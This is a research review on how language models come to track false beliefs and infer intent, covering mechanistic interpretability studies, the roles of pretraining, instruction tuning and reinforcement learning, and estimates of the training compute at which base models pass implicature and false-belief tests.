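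Part of the gap between the 3B and 7B models also came from difficulty recognising the task. With four worked examples, a 3B model scored 87% regardless of the order. Worked examples failed to help on sentences that set Anna's belief against reality, where they taught the 3B model to rely on the order of the clauses. The gap therefore doesn't establish a fixed minimum model size for every kind of belief tracking.

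### How a model looks back at the story

Steele and colleagues showed that inferred beliefs depend on what the character saw, but they didn't trace the steps inside the network. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, had traced similar steps in post-trained models. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, the process goes roughly like this:

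1. The network labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first container and beer the first drink.
2. At the word "beer", it stores the labels for Bob and the bottle beside the label "first drink".
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the same two labels reach its last token. Attention finds the matching labels at "beer" and retrieves "first drink".
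4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses that label to find the word "beer" itself.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. Unlike an induction head, a lookback relies on the network copying the same label both to where the information is stored and to where the model will need it. Storing information this way suits a model trained on next-token prediction, because the model processes a story before later text shows which details are needed.

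The best evidence comes from an experiment with two stories. The right answer was "coffee", the second drink, in the original story and "tea", the first drink, in the other. When the researchers copied the state of the last token from the tea story into the coffee story at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the coffee story and the right answer to neither. The copied state held the label "first drink", and the model used it to look up a drink in the coffee story. After layer 56, the same copying produced "tea", because by then the state contained the word itself.

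If the story also says that Bob can observe Carla, the model should be able to answer a question about what Bob believes is in her cup. Prakash and colleagues found another lookback, between layers 24 and 31, that brings information about the observed character into the answer. They think it retrieves Carla's label, but they couldn't be sure because the stories had only two characters.

Base models may not use this mechanism. The experiments used three post-trained models and a prompt that explained the rules, including that characters know only what they do or see. The researchers analysed only stories the model answered correctly. On the same task, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 87% without statements about who could see whom, but only 43% with them. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 28% and 6%, although it solved the test with Carol and the painters. The question-and-answer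 format probably made the task harder. Steele and colleagues suggest that a lookback puts inferred beliefs into the value slot, which is plausible but untested at the circuit level.

### Probes, steering and a small set of parameters

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used a simpler method. In one story, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers fitted linear probes to each attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct to predict whether a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" was true and whether Noor would think so. Probes on many heads predicted the truth accurately. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than guessing, but some in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

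A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Zhu and colleagues also pushed the heads' activity towards the state "Noor believes this, but it is false". The table shows the accuracy of Mistral and another post-trained model before and after.

| Model | False beliefs | True beliefs | Both versions of a story right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 33% → 66% | 95% → 85% | 31% → 58% |
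| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 47% → 74% | 73% → 63% | 37% → 38% |

Pushing the heads in random directions had little effect. The last column is the most informative, because a general bias towards false beliefs would raise one score and lower the other. Such a bias seems to explain most of the change in DeepSeek. Mistral's improvement is more convincing. Steering along the same direction also raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting what a mistaken character would do, from 30% to 40%.

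*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that an AI system planned and ran on attention heads in the base model Pythia-1B. Switching off one head lowered accuracy on questions about another person's stated belief from 86% to 34%, but left accuracy on the corresponding factual questions at 71%. Switching off a different group of heads lowered factual accuracy from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on stated beliefs to 100%. Most of the ability to report stated beliefs appeared within 2,000 of the model's 143,000 training updates.

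These heads may have little to do with belief, though. In Wang and colleagues' example, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the prompt doesn't mention the true location, New Jersey. A head that copies places from the prompt would help with the question about James, while heads that recall facts would help with the question about the world. That would also explain why a model with a billion parameters could do this so early in training. Steele and colleagues put both colours in the text, which makes copying a less likely explanation.

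Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that most affected performance on false-belief tasks. From these they excluded the ones most important for predicting ordinary text, and they replaced the rest with average values. Changing as few as 0.001% of a model's parameters seriously impaired its performance. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on the false-belief stories and their controls fell from 66.9% to 43.4%. Random changes of the same kind had no such effect.

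But the change also made the models worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most scored lower on MMLU. The changed parameters mainly affected rotary position encoding, a common way of giving attention information about how far apart two tokens are. Jamba, a model without it, did slightly better after the change. Wu and colleagues also tried about 25 settings for each model and reported the most damaging one, which makes the effect look larger. A news release from the Stevens Institute of Technology quotes one of the researchers as saying that models use such position-tracking patterns to form internal "beliefs". The results fit the more modest conclusion that following a story about beliefs depends on keeping track of where things are in the text.

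### Does the network use these parts by itself?

An experiment that changes a network's answer doesn't necessarily reveal how the network normally produces it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, arbitrarily complicated maps can match any network to any algorithm. Steele and colleagues avoided this extreme case by using only linear slices, but those can also mislead.

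*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a tiny network to show how copying part of a model's activity can mislead. One unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, while another is connected to the output but never varies. Copying a direction that mixes the two transfers the variation to the connected unit, so the output changes through a route the network doesn't normally use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a real example from a task about choosing the right name. Copying one direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while copying the layer's whole output had little effect. Other researchers have replied that effects like this can still be meaningful.

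Steele and colleagues addressed this worry by removing the router from an otherwise normal run rather than copying anything in. In OLMo-2-7B, this lowered accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router lowered accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Results in Qwen2.5-7B were similar. Removing a random slice of the same size made little difference. Together, these results are good evidence that the network normally uses the router.

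The experiments have other limits. They used three main kinds of short story and four colours, although the slot also worked with materials in place of colours. The main copying experiments had fewer than 100 test items each. Qwen2.5-7B met the researchers' accuracy requirements on only one of five samples of stories, while the 14B model met them on all five. In Qwen, copying the belief slice into a question already about belief sometimes disrupted the answer, which wouldn't happen if the slice were a clean switch.

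The central stories also had only one believer, so a router that selects "the believed colour" would succeed whether or not it recorded that the belief was Anna's. A router that didn't record whose belief it was might confuse David with Marta when the wine moves, as OLMo 2 13B seemed to do. The lookback distinguishes between characters, but the evidence for it comes from post-trained models.

### Why a belief router is not yet a belief

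The same kind of router also handles contexts that don't involve minds. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele and colleagues used sentences such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They found a slice that controlled answers about one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and applied it to others, including paintings, beliefs and the past. On average it changed the answer 79–92% of the time, compared with about 30–40% for a random slice. The router therefore seems to select the answer according to a given source, such as a painting or a belief.

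This worked in Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, which had all failed the test with Carol and the painters. A model can evidently separate contexts before it can reliably infer what someone saw.

Philosophers usually expect a belief to be more than a labeled piece of information. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling a model's internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the state should tend to be right, agree with related states, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. These criteria concern the model's own beliefs, and a model could record that Anna thinks the cup is blue without believing anything itself. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the router meets the criteria.

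It is also unclear whether the model uses its record of Anna's belief when predicting what she will do. People attribute beliefs to one another largely to predict behaviour, but Steele and colleagues asked only what a character thinks. Their companion paper gives a reason not to assume that the same record affects predictions of behaviour. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. One slice always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who received the object, which a different slice controlled. The separation was less clear in Falcon3-3B, and the experiment wasn't about beliefs. Even so, a slice that changes what a model says David thinks might not change where it predicts he will go to get the wine. This matters because Trott and colleagues found that the word "thinks" itself makes models favour the old location.

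## What imitation alone gives and what later training adds

A model can predict where David will look for the wine and still fail to do what its user wants. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give the example of a model that reads "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" and continues with "Give me a recipe for cake". This is a reasonable prediction for a base model, because many web pages list requests one after another and a single line gives little evidence that a recipe comes next. The model may have picked up that the writer wants a recipe, but it was trained only to predict the rest of the page.

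### Showing the task in the prompt

A user can get an answer from a base model by writing a prompt that looks like a document in which the answer would come next. If the prompt contains three questions, each followed by a short answer, and then a fourth question, the most likely continuation is another short answer. In Xie and colleagues' terms, the user's task is the hidden concept, and the examples are evidence about it. Examples can also clarify an ambiguous prompt. A user who writes only "hot:" could want the opposite, a rhyme or a translation, but adding "big: small" on the line above makes "cold" a good guess.

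In 2020, Brown and colleagues' work on GPT-3 popularized putting examples of a task in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more. The examples didn't contain the answers to the new questions, so they probably helped mostly by showing what kind of answer the user wanted.

A model trained only by imitation infers what kind of document it is reading and continues it accordingly, which may not be what the user wants. If a prompt contains three example answers and two are wrong, a model that imitates well should predict another wrong answer, although the user presumably wants a correct one.

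### InstructGPT and the value of a small tuned model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 models to follow requests. OpenAI first trained a model to imitate good responses. It then trained a second model to predict how people ranked the first model's responses, and used those predictions as rewards to train the first model further with reinforcement learning. Raters preferred responses from the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

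The small model almost certainly knew less than GPT-3, but it used what it knew to answer the request. The rankings also gave it information that ordinary text lacks about which of several plausible responses a user would prefer. People preferred the small model's responses, but this doesn't show that it was better at working out what people mean. The same caution applies to the lead of preference-tuned models in Yu and colleagues' ALTPRAG test.

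### How little training it takes

The ability to follow requests seems to be present before later training, since teaching a new skill should take a lot of data and two studies needed little or no training data. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) got strong results in *LIMA* from about 1,000 carefully chosen requests and responses. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used no further training in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. Their URIAL prompt, which Yu and colleagues used, is enough to make an untuned model behave much like an assistant.

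Hewitt and colleagues gave two base models even less instruction, training them on the LIMA responses with the requests deleted, so the models saw, for example, a recipe but not the request for it. They also trained the models on a single kind of task, such as writing poems from titles. They then gave each trained version ordinary requests, and a language model compared its responses with those of the same base model after normal instruction tuning. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version won, where 50% would mean it did as well as the instruction-tuned model.

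| What the base model trained on | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B (February 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A language model whose further training used only poems would still write a recipe or a biography when asked. The poems could not have taught it to recognize a request for a recipe, so it must have learned this earlier, from imitating ordinary text. Further training on chess games barely helped, so the choice of training data matters. Hewitt and colleagues got a similar effect in Llama-2-7B without further training, using three handwritten rules that gradually made ending the response more likely, discouraged repetition and adjusted the probabilities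 of 15 words. This version won 24.4% of its comparisons. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses the same method of training on responses alone.

The researchers also tested whether the base models already connected requests with responses. Llama-2-7B gave the right response a higher probability than a response to a different request 80.4% of the time before instruction tuning and 77.4% of the time after it. This is weaker evidence than the results in the table, where the models had to write the responses themselves. In this test, a model could often succeed just by matching topics, such as a question about tiramisu with a response that mentions mascarpone.

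All of this concerns requests that state fairly openly what the user wants. It doesn't show that a base model can tell when a user needs something other than what they asked for.

### Many attempts at a problem

For mathematics and programming, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. This greatly improves scores, which raises the question of whether the model has learned to solve new problems or is only more reliable on those it could already sometimes solve.

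One way to find out is to allow many attempts and count a problem as solved if any of them succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. It will solve about 1% of the problems with one attempt at each and about 92% with 256. A trained model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others will solve 50% either way. The trained model is far more useful, even though the base model can solve more of the problems when given many attempts.

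Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics, with no other training in between. The versions with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

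A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, especially if it has hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, which it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself.

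Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions written by a stronger model, extended the range of problems the model could solve. It is also next-token training, so here imitation added abilities that reinforcement learning hadn't.

Later work partly supports Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small Qwen model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But it already succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were well within its ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning of this kind changes the probabilities of a model's outputs more than its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

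### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds something

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a lower score at 256 attempts doesn't mean a model has learned nothing new. Training typically samples eight solutions per problem. If one of the eight is right, the model's chance of solving the problem in a single attempt is probably around 1/8, and it is almost certain to succeed within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can barely raise its score at 256 attempts, but it makes the model's solutions less varied, which can stop it from solving other problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer, its average score on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt, and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

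Chen and colleagues found that during training the model became able to solve some problems the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Their final method raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, which amounts to three more of the test's 30 problems. On three other tests, it changed pass@256 by less than half a percentage point.

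The best evidence for new skills comes from experiments where researchers know exactly what the model saw in pre-training. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer on an invented puzzle in which rules replace short strings of letters with single letters. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "a" in two steps. The pre-training text contained only single steps. The hardest problems needed more steps than the model had room to write, so it could solve them only by combining several steps into one.

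The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts, using valid combined steps such as "bae" to "a". Abdulsalam and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-4B, in which the model had to simplify logic circuits. The starting model, which had already learned single steps from examples, rarely solved circuits over the length limit even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 within 16 attempts. The models learned a shorter method in both experiments, but the results depend heavily on the length limit, because with more room the starting models might have solved many of these problems step by step.

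The experiment also compared reinforcement learning with a kind of self-imitation, in which the model trains on its own successful solutions. Scores rose faster at first with self-imitation but then levelled off. A solution can reach the right answer despite containing an invalid step, and a model that imitates the solution learns that step too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed solutions, so it can discourage steps that appear more often in them than in successful ones.

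In *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to use an invented language to write programs that sorted robots by coloured tape. It solved none of the problems in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reinforce. The researchers restarted training with partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. Almost nothing worked for about 450 training steps. Then the model suddenly found the method, and it eventually solved every problem. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so the result shows what reinforcement learning can teach but not what imitation had left out.

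### When it adds and when it only selects

Both sets of findings may be right, for different kinds of problem. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved the score with one attempt but not with 128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models had seen, raised the score with 128 attempts on longer problems by up to 42%. Real models have seen huge amounts of ordinary mathematics, which could explain why Yue and colleagues found no such gain.

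Reinforcement learning transferred the skill to the same kind of arithmetic in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, only if the pre-training text included enough simple problems in that setting. It failed when those problems made up 0.1% or less of the text and succeeded when they made up 1%.

Researchers disagree about how much a model must already have learned before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine skills in new ways. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can build new combinations once a model has the component skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the component skills weren't enough, and models learned to chain three to five calculations only if they had already seen chains of two.

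Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. Giving the models a few solutions from a stronger model to imitate, for problems at the edge of what each could solve, raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models.

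Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, attribute the loss of variety to supervised tuning. They trained a model with a billion parameters from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to its checkpoints. At the checkpoint after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on school mathematics from about 2% to 18% with one attempt. It also raised the score with 32 attempts, although some runs from checkpoints this early failed. The score with 32 attempts fell only when the model had first trained on worked solutions. Supervised tuning can't easily explain the findings of Yue and colleagues, because their mathematics models also skipped it. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, which may be too few for a base model to catch up with one trained by reinforcement learning.

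All these studies used problems whose answers a program can check, so the results may not carry over to intent. No program can check, for example, whether someone's remark about work was meant as a refusal. The evidence on false beliefs is mixed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that post-training raised overall accuracy somewhat. They also found that instruction tuning weakened the misleading effect of the word "thinks", while training for reasoning strengthened it.

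### Whether an imitator can outdo the people it imitates

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that a model trained to imitate people is not necessarily limited to their level of ability, because predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves, as in "8051 = 83 × 97". The writer could start with 83 and 97 and multiply them. A model that predicts text from left to right has to factor 8051 to predict what follows. Similarly, a scientist writing a paper can look up the result of an experiment, whereas the model has to predict it from the description of the experiment.

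The argument shows that human ability doesn't limit how well a model could predict text, but training may not produce a model that exceeds that ability. For example, learning to factor large numbers would lower the loss on very few tokens, so a network may never learn to do it.

Intent is a more promising case. A novelist knows why a character is lying, but a model has to infer the reason from the text. It has to do this for thousands of novelists with different habits, while a person needs to understand only the people they meet. A model that predicted all these novelists well would in some ways have to be a better judge of character than any of them.

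However, a model can predict well and still perform badly. A model that perfectly predicts the moves of weak chess players will itself play weak chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on records of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in its training data. They proved that low-temperature sampling can allow this. Lowering the temperature makes a model favour its most probable choices more strongly. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

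Suppose that in some position, players find the best move 40% of the time and make each of three different mistakes 20% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model copies these proportions and plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.1, it plays the best move 99.7% of the time, because the players' mistakes are split among three moves and the best move is still the most common one. If 60% of players made the same mistake, lowering the temperature to 0.1 would cut the model's chance of finding the best move from 40% to less than 2%. Low temperature therefore helps only when people's errors mostly differ, and it can't produce a move that almost nobody plays.

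The tests of implicature and false belief already work a little like this, because they measure only which of two endings the model gives a higher probability. A base model could in principle outscore most of the people it learned from, as long as those people misread things in different ways.

### Base models that have already seen instructions

Base models increasingly train on more than ordinary text, contrary to what studies of imitation assume. Many developers now add a late stage of next-token training, called mid-training, before any post-training. According to Zhang, Neubig and Yue, this stage often uses text in the form of instructions and responses. Web pages written since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 can also contain chatbot output, so a model that imitates them is partly imitating post-trained models. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests choosing mid-training data to supply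 the skills that reinforcement learning will later need. If developers do this, it will be even harder to tell what a base model learned from ordinary writing.

This affects some of the main evidence. OLMo 2's mid-training mix includes FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions. The base models that Yu and colleagues tested on party invitations and similar dialogues had been trained on that mix. Bansal and colleagues drew their pre-training text from the same mix, so even their earliest checkpoints may have seen some instructions.

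Three groups of open models allow a cleaner test:

- The Pythia models learned from a collection of text published in 2020, before chatbots were common. Their weakness is that they trained on too little text to pass the false-belief tests.
- The developers of the February 2024 version of OLMo-7B did not deliberately include instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues chose it for this reason, and it behaved much like Llama-2-7B, whose training data is not public. Deliberate instruction data therefore isn't necessary for their result.
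- OLMo 2 has public checkpoints from before mid-training. Even these are not perfectly clean, because most of their web text came through a filter that favoured pages resembling responses to instructions. But the pages themselves are mostly human writing.

The false-belief results are fairly good evidence of what imitation alone gives, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues reported OLMo 2's scores at the end of the main pre-training stage. By then, the 32B model's answers already depended strongly on what David had seen. For implicature, the clearest evidence is still GPT-3's 68.7% with five examples, from 2020. Running the same dialogues on OLMo 2 just before and just after mid-training would show how much of the newer models' lead comes from instruction data.

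## How many training FLOPs the models that pass these tests used

Studies of implicature and false belief mostly compare models by parameter count. Calculating training compute also requires the number of tokens each model was trained on, which only some developers publish. The FLOP figures in the tables below come from applying the 6ND rule to those two numbers, not from the studies themselves.

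### Implicature

The scores in this table are for the yes-or-no dialogues with no examples in the prompt. Guessing would give 50% on these dialogues, and people averaged 86.2%.

| Base model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOPs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 63.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7 billion | 4.05 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 | 71.7% |
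| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | 67.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13 billion | 5.6 trillion | 4.4 × 10^23 | 70.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 69.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 32 billion | 6.6 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 75.5% |

The OLMo 2 token counts come from the model's developers, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. For the 7B model, training compute is 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4.05 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOPs. Walsh and colleagues estimate 1.8 × 10^23, which implies about 7.4 billion parameters, and *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) estimates 2.0 × 10^23, so estimates for the same model can differ by about 20%. Walsh and colleagues don't give a figure for Qwen3 because its architecture differs, but *ÜberWeb* applies the 6ND rule to it and gets the same results as the table for the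 1.7B and 4B models.

Every model in the table beat chance, so the table gives only an upper limit on the compute needed for weak sensitivity to implicature, the 1.3 × 10^23 FLOPs used to train Qwen3 0.6B. The real threshold is probably lower. Yu and colleagues also list earlier results, including 61.0% for OPT-13B, an open model from 2022. OPT-13B probably used less compute than Qwen3 0.6B, because matching it would have required about 1.7 trillion training tokens, and the most that Wei and colleagues list for any model that year is 1.34 trillion. The largest GPT-2 model, from 2019, scored 51.3%, which is no better than guessing.

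The scores don't follow compute closely. GPT-3 scored low without examples, and Qwen3 4B scored about the same as OLMo 2 7B despite using five times as much compute.

### False belief

Some models with known training compute fail the false-belief test and others pass, so we can put the threshold between them. The table gives two scores on the passages about David and the wine. The first covers only the passages where David is away and the last sentence says "thinks". The second averages all four conditions. Chance is 50% for both.

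| Base model | Training tokens | Training FLOPs | False belief with "thinks" | All four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^22 | 40% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | 2.4 × 10^22 | 29% | 52% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 56% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 94% | 64% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 98% | 73% |

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the OLMo 2 models at the end of the main pre-training stage, so the token counts are slightly lower than in the first table. Rivière and colleagues averaged their Pythia scores over the whole training run. Pythia 12B never scored clearly above chance.

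OLMo 2 1B's compute is less certain than the others'. Walsh and colleagues put it at 3.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, which would mean that the "1B" model has nearly 1.5 billion parameters. At that higher figure, the most compute used by a model that failed is 3.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, and the least used by a model that passed is 1.6 × 10^23, about five times as much.

However, the 7B model only just counts as a success. It got 27 of 48 answers right (56%), and random guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. The better evidence is that David's absence changed its answers when the sentence contained "thinks", though hardly at all when it contained "goes to get". The 13B model is a much clearer success. Counting only clear successes, the compute threshold for weak sensitivity to false beliefs lies between 3.5 × 10^22 and 3.9 × 10^23 FLOPs, about an elevenfold range.

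Checkpoints should narrow this range because they show how one model improves as its training compute grows. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that the 7B model needed at least 300 billion tokens to stay above chance on the false-belief passages, but elsewhere give the figure as 12.5% of the training data, or about 490 billion tokens. Those counts correspond to 1.3 × 10^22 and 2.0 × 10^22 FLOPs. Both are lower than the total training compute of Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 1B, which failed. If the 7B model could really track beliefs by then, no single compute threshold fits all three models.

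But the 7B model may just have begun to favour the old location in every story. Its scores were also erratic, and its false-belief accuracy later fell. When Rivière and colleagues averaged over true and false beliefs, the 7B and 13B models improved only towards the end of the main pre-training stage. So the checkpoints do little to narrow the range. The 7B model's own threshold could be anywhere from about 10^22 to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, depending on what counts as passing.

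### Whether FLOPs alone set the boundary

Rivière and colleagues took the failures of Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 1B to mean that a model needs both enough parameters and enough text. But the two models used almost the same compute, and every OLMo 2 model that did better used several times as much, so a FLOP threshold alone would explain the final scores equally well.

The test with Carol and the two painters is a better way to tell these explanations apart. In Steele and colleagues' results, the 7B models were reliable without examples and the smaller ones weren't. According to Walsh and colleagues, Qwen2.5 models trained on at most 18 trillion tokens, and the developers declined to give the count for each size. With 18 trillion tokens, the compute would be:

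| Model | Training FLOPs | Reliable without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 5.0 × 10^21 | No |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.7 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | up to 3.2 × 10^23 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | up to 7.6 × 10^23 | Yes |

(Mistral-7B, which was also reliable, is missing because its developer hasn't disclosed its token count.)

If Qwen2.5-3B was trained on the full 18 trillion tokens, it used nearly twice as much compute as OLMo 2 7B and still failed. It would have used less only with fewer than about 9.4 trillion tokens. This is fairly good evidence against a FLOP threshold that holds for every model. It isn't conclusive, because Steele and colleagues used both base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 7B, and the 3B model did well when given worked examples.

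The 41 models that Trott and colleagues tested on the wine passages provide another check. Taking logarithms of the 6ND rule gives

log C = log 6 + log N + log D.

If accuracy depended only on total compute C, ten times as many parameters N would help as much as ten times as many tokens D. Trott and colleagues found that only parameters made a significant difference. This is only moderate evidence against compute alone explaining accuracy, because models in the same family are often trained on similar amounts of text (about 300 billion tokens for all the Pythia models), which makes it hard to separate the effect of the amount of text from other differences between families. Parameters, tokens and instruction tuning together explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy.

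Among the implicature results, the best comparison is between Qwen3 0.6B and OLMo 2 7B, which used similar amounts of training compute. OLMo 2 7B had twelve times as many parameters, was trained on a ninth as much text, and scored 8 points higher. That gap is too large to come from chance in the choice of test items. But OLMo 2's training text included tasks written as instructions, which may have helped it identify what kind of answer fits.

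Adding parameters or layers doesn't always help either. This table compares GPT-3 with the OLMo 2 models on the same implicature test. Width is the length of the vector the network keeps for each token.

| Base model | Layers | Width | Training tokens per parameter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 1.7 | 57.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 579 | 71.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 431 | 70.5% |
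| OLMo 2 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 206 | 75.5% |

GPT-3 has the most layers, the widest vectors and by far the most parameters, but the lowest score. Even with five examples in the prompt, it scored 68.7%, below OLMo 2 7B's score with none. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so it probably had far more capacity than its training could use.

No two models here differ only in depth. The 13B and 32B versions of OLMo 2 have the same width, but the larger model's better scores can't be attributed to its 24 extra layers alone. Its layers are also bigger, with about 500 million parameters each compared with 325 million, and it was trained on about a trillion more tokens.

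The results suggest that models need both a large enough network and enough training text, and that extra of one only partly makes up for too little of the other. The kind of text probably matters too. At 300 billion tokens, OLMo 2 7B had trained on about as much text as Pythia 12B did in total, with fewer parameters. If it really was better at false-belief tasks by then, the most likely reasons are that its training text suited those tasks better or that its developers trained it more efficiently.

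### Compute for weak sensitivity, reliable success and human level

**Weak sensitivity.** A base model needs at most about 10^23 training FLOPs, and possibly far fewer, to do somewhat better than chance on implicature. For false beliefs, the best estimate is around 10^23, but the true figure could be three or four times higher or lower. Models in 2022 began to beat chance on MMLU at close to this compute. Learning simpler kinds of intent takes much less. The network that learned to tell praise from complaint in product reviews used about 2 × 10^19 FLOPs.

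Suppose **reliable success** means getting at least three-quarters of the items right in every condition. On implicature, only OLMo 2 32B reaches that level without examples, at 1.3 × 10^24 training FLOPs. Its score is 75.5%, so it could fall below three-quarters on a different set of dialogues. On false beliefs, the same model passes when the sentence says "goes to get", scoring 83% when David was away and 75% when he watched. The 13B model doesn't pass with this wording, so the training compute needed in the OLMo 2 family lies between 3.9 × 10^23 and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOPs for this version of the test.

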